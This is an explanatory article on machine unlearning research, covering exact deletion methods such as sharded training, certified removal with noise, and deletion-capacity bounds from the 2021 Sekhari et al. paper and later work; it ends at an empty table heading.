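# The 2021 unlearning paper by Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh and its place in certified data-removal research

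## Exact deletion, from Cao and Yang to sharded training

Machine unlearning is the study of how to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. The usual case is a person who withdraws consent after a company or hospital has trained a model on their record. In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh (2021) asked how many training points a model can lose before it does badly on new data. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how to make the model exactly what it would have been without the deleted data, and how to do so with little computation.

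### The deletion problem

Erasing a record from a database does not change the parameters of a model already trained on that record. Cao and Yang (2015), in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, describe a lab member who lent his laptop to a friend. The friend searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and Google kept sending the owner news about the show even after he deleted the search. More seriously, attackers can extract information about individual training records from models trained in standard ways, as Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi point out in *Descent-to-Delete* (2020).

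The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but does not make clear whether that right covers models already trained on the data. In draft guidance from 2020, quoted in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021), the UK regulator warned that erasure might be impossible without retraining or deleting the model.

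Retraining from scratch on the remaining data is the obvious remedy, but for a modern model it can take weeks and cost millions. The company must also keep the whole training set for as long as the model is in use, which takes storage and may violate limits on how long a company can hold raw personal data.

A training set has n points, the model has d parameters, and a deletion request covers m of the points. A loss function measures how badly a setting of the parameters does on one point. The average loss over the training set is the empirical loss, which training tries to minimise. The expected loss on a new point from the same source is the population risk, which is what matters to anyone who uses the model. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so an optimiser that keeps reducing the loss can't get stuck at a worse one. A strongly convex loss also has a single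 lowest point and curves upward from it at a guaranteed rate, like a bowl. Deep neural networks have non-convex losses, and training can end at many different parameter settings.

### Exact unlearning and sums

Training usually involves chance, such as in the order the algorithm reads the data, so two runs on the same data give different models. A definition of deletion therefore has to compare distributions of models. Under the standard definition, from *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019), a deletion operation is exact if the model it returns has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch without the deleted point. The paper also mentions a relaxed version, in which the two distributions need only be close. Retraining from scratch trivially meets the exact definition, so the difficulty is in meeting it with less computation. The definition does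 not address privacy, and Ginart and colleagues remark that an algorithm that printed out its training data could support exact deletion.

The cheapest exact deletions are subtractions. Suppose the model is a single number w and its loss on a point z is (w − z)². The average of the training points then minimises the empirical loss. With the five points 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the learner stores the average, 6. Someone asks it to delete 8 and 10. Their share of the average is 18/5 = 3.6, and taking that away leaves 2.4. Three points remain out of five, so the learner multiplies by 5/3 and gets 4, which is indeed the average of 2, 4 and 6. In general,

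new average = n/(n − m) × (old average − sum of the deleted points/n).

The 2021 paper uses this example too. The learner needs only the stored average, the count n and the points to be deleted, not the remaining data. The updated average is exactly right for the remaining points but may be poor for new data, and the 2021 paper starts from that difference.

Cao and Yang, who coined the term "machine unlearning", saw that many learning algorithms, like the average, depend on the training data only through a small, fixed number of sums, each adding up some function of the individual points. For example, a naive Bayes spam filter estimates how often spam contains the word "prize" by dividing the number of spam messages with that word by the total number of spam messages. To forget a spam message containing "prize", it subtracts one from each count and divides again.

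Cao and Yang rebuilt a malware detector called Zozzle in this form by changing 21 lines of code. Unlearning a sample took just under a second, compared with 26 hours for retraining. They measured no speedup on a PDF malware detector, because their largest dataset for it contained 65 files and starting the program took longer than learning.

Other algorithms, including gradient descent and k-means clustering, compute new sums at every step, and the choice of sums depends on the previous step's result. Deleting a point may therefore change an early step and everything after it. Cao and Yang subtracted the point's contribution from the final sums and continued running the algorithm until it converged again. If the algorithm can converge to only one model, this gives the retrained model. If it can converge to several, they counted the deletion as complete as long as the result matched one of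 the models that retraining might have produced, which is a looser test than equality of distributions.

### Clustering that most deletions leave alone

Ginart and colleagues used k-means as their test case for the stricter standard. The method sorts points into k groups and represents each group by its centre, the average of its members. The usual procedure assigns every point to its nearest centre, recomputes the centres, and repeats. Every point affects every round, so deleting one could in principle change the entire run.

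Their first algorithm, quantised k-means, makes such disturbances rare by rounding. After each iteration, it moves every centre to the nearest corner of a randomly positioned grid and saves the results. In a cluster of 10,000 points with coordinates between 0 and 1, removing one point shifts each coordinate of the centre by at most about 0.0001. If the grid lines are 0.01 apart, that shift changes the rounded value at most about one time in a hundred. When a deletion request arrives, the algorithm uses the saved results to check whether removing the point would have changed any rounded centre. If so, or if the point was among the starting centres, it retrains from scratch. Otherwise, a run without the point would have ended in the same place, so the model can stay as it is. A coarser grid makes retraining less frequent but produces worse clusters.

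The second algorithm, divide-and-conquer k-means, randomly splits the points into groups, clusters each group separately, and then clusters the resulting centres. A deleted point affects only the clustering of its own group and the final clustering of the centres, so the algorithm needs to redo only those two steps.

In a test with 1,000 successive deletions on each of six datasets, the two algorithms ran on average more than 100 times faster than retraining after every request, but the speedup varied widely. Quantised k-means was 584 times faster on a dataset with a million points and 115 features, and only 2.2 times faster on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits with 784 features each. Divide-and-conquer varied less, from 13 to 71 times faster. Clustering quality was mostly close to that of ordinary k-means, but on a dataset of cell types the divide-and-conquer version's loss was 44%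 higher.

### Sharded training

The divide-and-conquer idea carries over easily to deep networks, unlike subtraction and rounding. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) built a general scheme around it called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training). The learner splits the data into disjoint shards and trains a separate model on each, sharing no information between them. The models vote on each prediction. To delete a point, the learner retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

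Slicing reduces retraining time further. Within a shard, the model trains on the first slice of the data, then on the first two, and so on, and the learner saves a copy of the model before adding each slice. Retraining can then start from the last copy saved before the deleted point was added. For a single request, the expected speed-up over sharding alone is at most 1.5 times, and the copies require extra storage.

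Sharding saves less retraining as the number of deletion requests grows. If m deletions arrive together and fall at random over S shards, the expected number of points to retrain on is n(1 − (1 − 1/S)^m) − m. With 20 shards and 60 requests, the affected shards hold about 95% of the data on average. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the advantage of sharding disappears once requests exceed three times the number of shards. Their main measurements used 20 shards of 50 slices each. In the table, the share of data in affected shards comes from the formula, and the other figures are theirs.

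| Dataset | Requests | Data in affected shards | Speed-up over retraining | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 34% | 4.63× | under 2 points |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 18 | 60% | 2.45× | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 classes) | 39 | 86% | 1.36× | 19.45 points (top-5) |

ImageNet's small speed-up seems to come more from the 39 requests than from the difficulty of the images. With only 4 requests on a smaller version of the dataset, the speed-up was eightfold. Accuracy still fell by 16.7 points on that smaller version, which has 100 classes, because splitting either dataset into shards leaves each model with few examples of each class.

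Bourtoule and colleagues could shrink the gap by starting every shard from a model pretrained on public images. On CIFAR-100, a 100-class image set, using ten shards then lowered top-1 accuracy by about 4 points and top-5 accuracy by under 1 point. Deleting any of the public data behind the pretrained model would still take a lot of computation, so this only helps when all the deletion requests concern the later training data. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts the sharding scheme to remove whole classes.

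### Whether sharded training is exact

In their review of earlier work, Sekhari and colleagues place SISA under a weaker notion of unlearning, which requires only that the output *could* have arisen without the deleted point. Neel and colleagues had said the same a year earlier. But Bourtoule and colleagues formally define unlearning in the strict sense, which requires identical distributions. The weaker reading probably comes from their wording elsewhere, which describes a model that "could plausibly have been trained" without the user's data.

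Later authors mostly followed the definition. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) and *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) both class SISA as exact. Gupta and colleagues proved that sharded retraining exactly reproduces the distribution of full retraining for any kind of model. The proof's six authors include all three who wrote *Descent-to-Delete*. The result holds as long as people choose what to delete without regard to the model's published outputs, and Gupta and colleagues show that it can fail otherwise.

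The two notions differ greatly. Suppose a learner produces model A 99% of the time when a certain record is in the data and model B 99% of the time when it is not. The learner trains with the record, produces A, and is then asked to delete the record. Under the weak notion it may keep A unchanged, because A could have arisen without the record. But anyone who sees A and knows how the learner behaves has 99-to-1 evidence that the record was there. Equality of distributions rules this out, because a learner that never changes its model would still have A after deletion far more often than if it had trained without the record.

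Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that real networks allow the same evasion. Using standard models and datasets, they took the training steps that had used the unwanted point and found substitute batches without it that would have moved the parameters by almost the same amount. A company could therefore leave its model untouched and present a training log in which the point never appears. They conclude that nobody can establish deletion by inspecting parameters, and that an auditor can only check whether the company ran a particular algorithm.

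On this evidence, the 2021 paper understates SISA's deletion guarantee, at least for deletion requests that don't depend on the published model. The looser test better describes Cao and Yang's treatment of k-means. The 2021 paper is right, however, that SISA has no bound on error, and the ImageNet result shows how much accuracy SISA can lose.

### What retraining reveals about those who stay

All of this work takes retraining from scratch as the ideal. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, argue that even this ideal can harm people who never asked for deletion. In their simplest example, five people submit the salaries 20, 31, 40, 55 and 70, and the published median is 40. Alice, who earns 70, asks for deletion. If the median of an even number of values is the lower of the middle two, the new median is 31. Alice now knows somebody else's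 salary, which she could not have learned had she stayed in the dataset.

Because publishing an exact median may itself reveal too much, Cohen and colleagues constructed a task that an algorithm can carry out once with strong privacy for everybody. The data include some marker records, and the number of markers determines which batch of statistical questions about the other records the algorithm must answer. Approximate answers to one batch reveal little. But an attacker who owns the markers can delete them one at a time, and perfect retraining then has to answer a new batch after each deletion, until the attacker can reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The number of records the attacker needs can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows.

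The task is artificial, and the theorem shows only that such tasks exist. But they also simulated an attack on ordinary k-means, with two clusters on a line and a full rerun after every deletion, and the attacker repeatedly identified other people's data points. Any definition that perfect retraining satisfies allows such attacks. They say this includes the definitions used by Cao and Yang, by Ginart and colleagues, and in the 2021 paper.

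They propose a different requirement, which they call undeleted-safety. Someone who knows only the first published output and the values of the deleted points must be able to simulate the whole sequence of later outputs, so that those outputs reveal nothing further about the people who remain. The exact median fails this requirement, but a stored sum meets it because each new total follows from the old total and the deleted value. The sums of Cao and Yang can be made to meet it in the same way.

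Undeleted-safety cannot replace the retraining standard on its own, though, because it protects only the people whose data remains. An algorithm that outputs one answer and then ignores every deletion request satisfies it, as Cohen and colleagues observe in the case of the median. A company would still need a separate guarantee for people who ask for deletion.

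## Approximate deletion with a statistical guarantee

Exact deletion takes little computation for sums, but most other models still need a good deal of retraining. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) shows why it is not enough for a deletion procedure to produce parameters close to those of the retrained model. In the paper's example, one weight of a linear model depends on a single training record, and training without that record sets the weight to exactly zero. If the deletion procedure leaves the weight at 0.001, anyone who inspects the parameters can tell that the record was there. To hide the record, the procedure has to add randomness, so that any given model is about as likely to come from deletion as from retraining.

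### Nearly equal distributions

The relaxed definition that Ginart and colleagues proposed alongside the exact one limits how much likelier a model can be after deletion than after retraining, but sets no limit in the other direction. Later researchers mostly use a two-sided condition. Let X be the model after deletion and Y the model retrained from scratch. The two are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

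Pr[X ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[Y ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[Y ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[X ∈ S] + δ.

Deletion that meets this condition is certified unlearning, which Guo and colleagues call certified removal. Setting ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning.

If ε = 1 and δ = 0, the probability of any result after deletion can differ from its probability after retraining by at most a factor of e, about 2.72. A result that retraining produces 10% of the time must therefore appear between 3.7% and 27% of the time after deletion. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that the company deleted a record or never had it. Seeing the model can make the observer at most 73% sure of either. With ε = 0.1, the limit is 52.5%. The learner in the previous section that kept model A after a deletion request gave observers 99-to-1 evidence, which corresponds to an ε of about 4.6.

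The condition also limits how well a statistical test can tell unlearned models from retrained ones. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) develops this interpretation. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of retrained models can correctly flag at most 13.6% of the models that once contained the record. The δ term allows for rare results that exceed the ratio limit. Guo and colleagues set δ to 1 in 10,000.

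### Why a private model needs no update

Differential privacy applies the same inequality to training. A training algorithm is differentially private if its outputs on any two datasets that differ in one record are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable. Algorithms usually achieve this by adding noise. The two datasets can be the full training set and the same set without a record that somebody wants deleted. A private model trained on the full set is therefore already hard to distinguish from one trained without that record, so the company can leave it unchanged.

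The drawback is lower accuracy, because the noise has to protect every record in advance, including those of people who never ask for deletion. Guo and colleagues note that most private models lose significant accuracy even at large values of ε. The guarantee also weakens with each deletion, so a model with ε = 0.1 for one record has only ε = 1 for ten. Ginart and colleagues point out that the company must therefore decide during training how many deletions to allow for.

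A model can support deletion without being private. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training points and gives each new point the label of the closest one, so erasing a stored point deletes it exactly. The goal of certified unlearning is to use less noise than differential privacy and less computation than retraining.

### One Newton step, with noise in the training loss

Guo and colleagues' method relies on the gradient and Hessian of the loss, which describe its slope and curvature. The gradient is a list of d slopes, one for each parameter, all of which are zero at the minimum. The Hessian is a d × d matrix that gives the rate at which each slope changes with each parameter.

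When points leave the training set, their share of the gradient goes with them, so the remaining slopes at the old parameters are no longer zero. A Newton step treats the curvature as constant and jumps to where the slopes would be zero again:

new parameters = old parameters + H⁻¹Δ,

where Δ is the deleted points' share of the gradient and H is the Hessian of the loss on the remaining data. The earlier example of deleting 8 and 10 from the average of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 shows how this works. The loss (w − z)² has slope 2(w − z), so at the old average of 6 the two points contribute slopes of −4 and −8, and Δ = −12. Each of the three remaining points contributes 2 to the curvature, so H = 6. The step is −12/6 = −2, and the new value is 4, which is what subtraction gave.

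The answer is exact because a squared loss has constant curvature. Least-squares regression also uses a squared loss, so the method needs no noise there. In logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no classification, the curvature varies, so the step lands slightly off the new minimum and leaves a small gradient. For one deletion, this gradient has length at most 1/(λ²(n − 1)) if each data point is scaled to length 1 or less. Here λ is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that makes the loss strongly convex.

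The direction of even a tiny residual can identify the deleted record. To hide it, Guo and colleagues draw a random vector b during training and add b·w to the loss. If deletion leaves a residual u, the resulting model is exactly what retraining would have produced with b − u in place of b. When the noise is spread widely compared with u, b and b − u are almost equally likely, so an observer who does not know b cannot reliably tell which produced the model.

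Residuals add up over successive deletions. The algorithm keeps a running total of upper bounds on them and retrains from scratch, with fresh noise, once the total exceeds σε/c, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ)). With ε = 1 and δ = 1/10,000, this threshold is about 0.23σ, so more noise allows more deletions but reduces accuracy. The general formula for the residual greatly overestimates it in practice, so Guo and colleagues compute a bound from the actual data, which is several orders of magnitude lower. Some records add much more to the total than others. Among handwritten 3s and 8s, oddly shaped digits required the largest updates.

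The proof covers regularised linear models with a differentiable convex loss. It applies only partly to deep networks. A company can use a network trained on public data to turn each input into a list of features, then train a linear model on those features, so that deletion has to change only the linear model. If the feature network is also trained on private data, the company can train it with differential privacy, and the two values of ε are added together.

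On a million photographs of scenes, with features from a public network and ε = 1, a deletion took 0.48 seconds and training took 124 seconds. Supporting more than 10,000 deletions before retraining lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. This raised the error rate by nearly half, though Guo and colleagues call the drop small. The method compares more favourably with differential privacy. On photographs of house numbers, with ε near 0.1 and support for ten deletions, a fully differentially private network reached 22.7% accuracy, while a differentially private feature network with a linear layer that supports deletion reached 71.2%. Deletion took 0.27 seconds, compared with an hour and a half for retraining.

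Later work found that the single Newton step depends on having many more data points than parameters. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) proved that when the two numbers are comparable, one step fails to preserve accuracy even for a single deletion, while two steps are enough. Pandey and colleagues, an overlapping group, attribute this failure to the form of Zou and colleagues' guarantee, which has no δ and requires disproportionately large noise. With Gaussian noise and a guarantee designed for it, one step is again enough.

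### Descent-to-Delete

Neel and colleagues wanted a method that could handle an endless series of deletion requests without periodic retraining. Their method uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to lower the loss. After each deletion, the algorithm starts from the current model and takes a few steps on the remaining data. It then adds Gaussian noise to the parameters and publishes the result, but keeps the noiseless version as the starting point for the next request.

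Errors do not build up, because with a strongly convex loss each step shrinks the distance to the minimum by at least a fixed factor, and deleting one point moves the minimum by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Suppose that each step halves the distance, that the company takes five steps per request, and that no deletion moves the minimum by more than s. Five steps divide the distance by 32. If the model is within s/31 of the old minimum, it is within s/31 + s = 32s/31 of the new one, and five steps bring it back to within s/31, however many deletions came before.

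Guo and colleagues' update lacks this property because it uses only the deleted points' gradient, so errors from earlier deletions remain. Descent-to-Delete computes the gradient on all the remaining data, so its steps also reduce those errors.

A model retrained from scratch would also end up close to the minimum, so the noise only has to hide a small difference between the two models. After t steps, the published model's training loss exceeds the minimum by roughly dγ^(2t)/(ε²n²), ignoring constants and logarithms, where each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by γ. Doubling the data cuts this excess to a quarter, as does taking one more step if each step halves the distance.

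The saving over retraining is modest. Retraining to the same accuracy takes ln(εn/√d) more steps, up to a constant. For a million records, 100 parameters and ε = 1, that expression is about 11.5, and each step of either method processes the whole dataset. In *Descend or Rewind?*, Mu and Klabjan (2025) add that the saving can vanish if retraining starts close enough to the minimum.

Neel and colleagues state their bounds for datasets that never fall below half their original size, so the bounds cover an arbitrarily long run of deletions only if the company also adds new data. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, they add a penalty on large weights. A heavier penalty reduces the noise needed but moves the minimum away from that of the original loss, which weakens the accuracy guarantee.

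According to Mu and Klabjan, almost every unlearning paper uses a variant of Descent-to-Delete as a baseline under the name "finetuning". That variant computes gradients on random batches of data and usually runs on neural networks, neither of which the original proof covers.

### When the stored model must also be clean

The guarantee so far covers only what the company publishes. The noiseless parameters on its servers may still carry traces of deleted records, which matters if someone breaks in. In *Forget Unlearning*, Chourasia and Shah (2022) also warn that stored partial computations can leak deleted information over a series of releases.

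Neel and colleagues call unlearning "perfect" if the entire saved state meets the indistinguishability condition. To meet it, the company discards the noiseless parameters and starts each update from the noisy published model. That model lies further from the minimum, so the algorithm needs more steps. The number of steps must also grow with the number of requests, but only as the logarithm of a logarithm. With 100 parameters, ε = 1, δ = 1/10,000 and steps that each halve the distance to the minimum, their formula requires 12 steps for the first request and 13 for the millionth. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) used Descent-to-Delete as a baseline in *Langevin Unlearning*. When they limited it to a single step, they had to let it keep the noiseless parameters because it could not otherwise meet the guarantee.

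Perfect unlearning matches the earlier accuracy up to constants when the loss is strongly convex. For other convex losses, Neel and colleagues could not make it work at useful settings.

### The two methods compared

| | Guo and colleagues | Neel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data used for a deletion | Deleted points, plus remaining data for the Hessian | Remaining data, at every step |
| Loss | Convex, for regularised linear models | Strongly convex, or convex with an added penalty |
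| Where noise enters | In the training loss, once per training run | In the parameters, before each publication |
| Accuracy promised | Small gradient of the training loss | Training loss close to its minimum |
| Long series of deletions | Residuals add up until retraining | Error stays bounded |

What someone can learn about a deleted record by comparing the models from before and after the deletion depends on when the noise is added. Guo and colleagues draw their noise once, so subtracting one set of parameters from the other reveals the update, which depends on the deleted record. Neel and colleagues add fresh noise each time and state that the pair of models is (2ε, 2δ)-differentially private. That does not seem to follow from their main theorem, which scales the noise to the small error left after the gradient steps, because the shift caused by the deleted record can be several times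 larger than that error. It is safer to read both guarantees as covering only a single published model.

Both accuracy guarantees cover the training loss but not the population risk. Both methods require the company to keep its training data. Guo and colleagues can compute the Hessian before any request arrives, but their algorithm for repeated deletions recalculates it from the remaining points each time.

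Many learning methods have to store some information beyond the trained model to handle deletions. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies deletion procedures that receive only the trained model and the points to forget. It shows that different datasets can produce the same model but require very different models after the same deletion. In Alice's salary example, if the second-lowest salary were 39 instead of 31, the median would still be 40, but the median after Alice left would be 39 instead of 31. The original median and Alice's salary are therefore not enough to work out the new median. The learner has to store something more, though it need not be the whole dataset. The 2021 paper uses a summary whose size does not depend on n.

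## Deletion capacity in the 2021 paper and the bounds proved since

Sekhari and colleagues judged the updated model by its population risk instead of its training loss. They gave the deletion procedure only the trained model, the points to delete and side information, which consists of statistics the learner stored during training. They wanted the size of this side information not to grow with n, which rules out keeping the whole dataset or a large collection of backup models.

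### Accuracy after the worst request

The people who ask for deletion may differ from those who stay, so a model can fit the remaining data as well as possible and still do badly on new data. For example, suppose 1,000 flips of a fair coin gave 500 ones and 500 zeros, and the model is a single number w with loss (w − z)², where z is the outcome of a flip. The best value for new flips is 0.5, and any other value has an excess risk of (w − 0.5)².

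If 100 people whose flips came up one ask for deletion, subtraction gives the exact average of the rest, 400/900 = 0.444, and the excess risk is 0.003. After 200 such deletions, the average is 300/800 = 0.375 and the excess risk is 0.016. Subtraction would still minimize the training loss on the remaining flips even if only one were left, so the rise in excess risk can't be detected from the training loss.

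Deletion capacity is the largest number of points that an algorithm can delete while keeping the excess risk at or below 0.01:

capacity = max { m : E[ max F(updated model) − F* ] ≤ 0.01 }.

Here F is the population risk and F* is its lowest achievable value. The inner maximum is over all deletion requests of up to m points, so the definition assumes an adversary who sees the training set and picks the most damaging request. The expectation averages over random training sets and the algorithm's randomness. For the 1,000 flips above, exact deletion crosses the threshold after 166 ones are deleted. The value 0.01 is arbitrary, and Sekhari and colleagues say any other small constant would do.

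Sekhari et al. also proved that for some losses and data sources, no algorithm can delete more than a fixed fraction of the data, even if it can read every remaining point. The proof uses two sources with slightly different averages. An adversary can delete points from a sample of either one so that the remaining points look the same. A certified algorithm must then return nearly the same model in both cases, and that model is wrong for at least one source.

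### One Newton step from a stored Hessian

The learner in the 2021 paper minimises the training loss and stores the Hessian H, the matrix of curvatures, at the minimum. When a request arrives, the deletion procedure first removes the deleted points' share of the curvature:

Ĥ = (nH − sum of the deleted points' Hessians)/(n − m).

It then takes one Newton step,

new parameters = old parameters + Ĥ⁻¹ × (sum of the deleted points' gradients)/(n − m),

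and adds Gaussian noise to every parameter. As in Guo and colleagues' method, the step uses only the deleted points' gradients. Because the Hessian is in storage, the procedure does not have to read the remaining data for the curvature either.

For a model with d parameters, the Hessian has d² entries, regardless of the number of records n in the dataset. With 10,000 parameters, that is 100 million numbers, a hundredth as many as in a dataset of a million records with 10,000 features each. Deletion time doesn't depend on n either and is about the time needed to invert a d × d matrix, which grows as d to a power between 2 and 2.38.

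Radić and colleagues give an example in which a stored Hessian would supply information that the model alone lacks. They use ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) with one coefficient per category, and each record belongs to one category and has the label +1 or −1. A category with equally many labels of each kind gets a coefficient of zero, whether it contains two records or six. With a penalty of strength 1, deleting one +1 record should change the coefficient to −1/2 in the category of two and to −1/6 in the category of six. The Hessian distinguishes these cases because its diagonal contains the number of records in each category.

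Radić and colleagues prove an impossibility result for the hard-margin support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. In two or more dimensions, no deletion procedure that sees only the model and the deleted points can meet a fixed finite ε on all datasets and still be useful, even for a single deletion.

Storage can also grow with the number of deletions. One example is a rule that labels everything to the right of a threshold as positive and puts the threshold at the leftmost positive training point. If the points can take N positions, ordinary training keeps about log(N/n) bits of information about the data. Supporting m deletions takes on the order of m log(N/n) bits, because each deletion can move the threshold to the next positive point. *Ticketed Learning-Unlearning Schemes* (2023) contains a similar result for exact deletion with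 rules that single out one input. The learner must remember which inputs occurred once and which occurred twice, so storage grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs. The 2021 paper's compact summary depends on the smooth, convex losses it assumes.

### From a squared error to d^(1/4)

The main theorem assumes that every point's loss is strongly convex at rate λ, has slope at most L, and has a Hessian that changes at a rate of at most M. Deleting m points then moves the minimum of the training loss by at most 2Lm/(λn). Because the curvature can change only gradually along the way, the Newton step misses the new minimum by at most an amount proportional to the square of that distance:

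distance from the retrained model ≤ 2ML²m²/(λ³n²).

If m is 1% of n, the minimum moves by on the order of 0.01, but the step misses the new minimum by only about 0.0001. The noise only has to hide that error, while a differentially private model needs enough noise to hide the whole move.

Adding noise to d parameters moves the model by a distance proportional to √d. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this raises the population risk by √d × m²/(εn²) after a Newton step and by √d × m/(εn) in a differentially private model, where m is the number of deletions and n is the number of training records. Fixing the allowed increase in risk and solving for m gives a deletion capacity of n√ε/d^(1/4) for the 2021 algorithm and nε/d^(1/2) for differential privacy. With a million records, 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, these formulas give 100,000 deletions for the 2021 algorithm and 10,000 for differential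 privacy.

Those two figures show only the effect of dimension, since they omit the 0.01 threshold and the other constants. The accuracy bound also has a term of about L²m/(λn) for the movement of the minimum. If L and λ are both 1, this term reaches 0.01 at about 10,000 deletions, however little noise the algorithm adds.

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Sekhari and colleagues add a penalty on large weights and get the same dependence on n, d and ε. The right strength of the penalty depends on m, so a company has to decide before training how many deletions to allow for. Pandey and colleagues point out that when the model is large relative to the data, strong convexity and bounded curvature, each at a fixed rate, rarely both hold. Zou and colleagues argue that the 2021 bounds are too loose to be useful in many such settings.

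### Noise on both sides of the comparison

The 2021 paper compares the updated model with a retrained model that has also passed through the deletion procedure, with an empty request, and so has also received Gaussian noise. The learning algorithm adds no noise, so a company that never gets a deletion request can publish the most accurate model available. Guo and colleagues' method does not allow this because it adds noise during training.

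The drawback is that the guarantee does not compare the updated model with the noise-free model that the learner outputs. Someone who can recognise an exact minimum of the training loss could tell that the company had run the deletion procedure. To prevent this, the company would have to add noise before publishing any model, which gives up the advantage. It would also have to set the noise for the largest request it allows, because noise scaled to the actual request would be zero when the request is empty.

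### The limit for methods based on differential privacy

Sekhari and colleagues showed that private models can support about n/√d deletions, but did not show that this is the maximum. They proved only that a method that ignores the deleted points cannot handle even one deletion if n is below roughly √d/ε. With 10,000 parameters and ε = 1, this result applies to datasets of fewer than about 100 points.

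Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, closed the gap. If α is the permitted excess risk, the capacity of these methods for convex losses is on the order of

nεα/√(d log(1/δ)),

and no cleverer private algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor. For strongly convex losses √α replaces α, which allows ten times as many deletions at a threshold of 0.01. The advantage of the 2021 algorithm in high dimensions is therefore real and does not come from a weak choice of private competitor.

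Huang and Canonne state their limit for every method without side information, which seems too broad for methods that use the deleted points. For example, subtracting the deleted points updates an average exactly in any number of dimensions and requires storing only the average and n. It is safer to apply the limit only to methods that ignore which points people want deleted. Methods without side information still matter because, as Huang and Canonne point out, stored side information can leak in a data breach.

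### A capacity that does not depend on dimension

Sekhari and colleagues left open whether capacity has to fall as the number of parameters grows. Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues (2024), in *The Utility and Complexity of In- and Out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning*, showed that it does not have to for smooth, strongly convex losses. Their procedure, like Descent-to-Delete, continues gradient descent on the remaining data and then adds Gaussian noise.

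The 2021 algorithm takes a single step and then adds enough noise to mask the remaining error. Allouah and colleagues instead choose noise small enough for the accuracy they want, then run the optimiser until the remaining error is small enough to be masked by that noise. With more parameters, the optimiser must get closer to the minimum, but the number of extra steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, d. The resulting capacity is on the order of n√α, a constant fraction of the dataset for any fixed threshold α. Known limits on estimating an average from corrupted data show that no algorithm can do better than this order.

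This answers the question only for procedures that can read the remaining data, so the company has to keep the training set, which the 2021 paper set out to avoid.

The original proof also contained an error, which Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026) explain and repair in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*. Kamath also co-wrote the 2021 paper. The proof treated the slope of the population risk as zero at the minimum of the training loss, but the population risk generally has its minimum elsewhere. If 520 of 1,000 fair coin flips come up one, the training loss has its minimum at 0.52, where the population risk (w − 0.5)² has a slope of 0.04. The repaired proof adds up the distances between the minima for the remaining data, for all the training data and for the source. Allouah and colleagues have since corrected their paper, and only numerical constants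 changed in the result.

They also drop the assumption that all the training data come from the same source as the test data. A company may want to delete records because they are corrupt, and a single extreme record can move the trained model arbitrarily far. Continuing to train that model after the deletion can then take longer than starting from scratch. They therefore train with a trimmed mean, which discards the largest and smallest gradients for each parameter before averaging the rest. On synthetic regression data with 1,000 points, deletion could take ten times as long without the trimming.

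### What any algorithm could achieve

Nobody had worked out how well plain retraining does on new data after a worst-case request. Regehr and colleagues did so, and compared it with the best that any certified algorithm could achieve. For smooth, strongly convex losses, retraining has an excess risk on the order of 1/n + (m/n)². The 1/n term is the ordinary error from learning from a finite sample. With a million records, the deletion term stays below it until about 1,000 deletions. The lowest excess risk that any algorithm can guarantee is on the order of

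1/n + (m/n)² × e^(−2ε/(d+2)).

Their upper and lower bounds differ by the condition number, the ratio between the highest and lowest curvature that the assumptions allow. For estimating an average, the bounds match up to a constant. Allowing a positive δ makes no real difference, whereas in differential privacy it often improves accuracy greatly.

The exponential factor is the most that an algorithm can gain over retraining by using the deleted data. The 2021 paper assumes that ε is at most 1, which makes the factor at least 0.51 even for a model with one parameter, and at least 0.9998 for a model with 10,000. Over the paper's whole range of ε, certified unlearning therefore cannot be substantially more accurate than retraining, up to the condition number. The 2021 algorithm does save time and storage.

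A large gain requires ε to be much larger than d. With 10,000 parameters, cutting the deletion term to a tenth takes an ε of about 11,500, which gives no meaningful privacy protection. With two parameters, the same reduction takes an ε of 4.6, which still allows 99-to-1 evidence that a record was in the data. The improvement, which Regehr and colleagues describe as exponential, therefore has little practical value for models of any size.

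Their improved analysis of the Newton step matters more in practice. The original proof bounded the increase in loss by multiplying the distance from the best model by the steepest slope of the loss. But the loss is almost flat close to the minimum, so the increase there grows with the square of the distance. In the coin-flip example, shifting the average by 0.056 raised the loss by only 0.003. The new analysis also assumes an upper limit on curvature. The table applies the bounds to a million records, 10,000 parameters, ε = 1 and a threshold of 0.01. It sets the remaining constants and logarithms to 1, so the deletion counts are rough and useful mainly for comparison.

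| Method | Reads remaining data for a deletion | Excess risk | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
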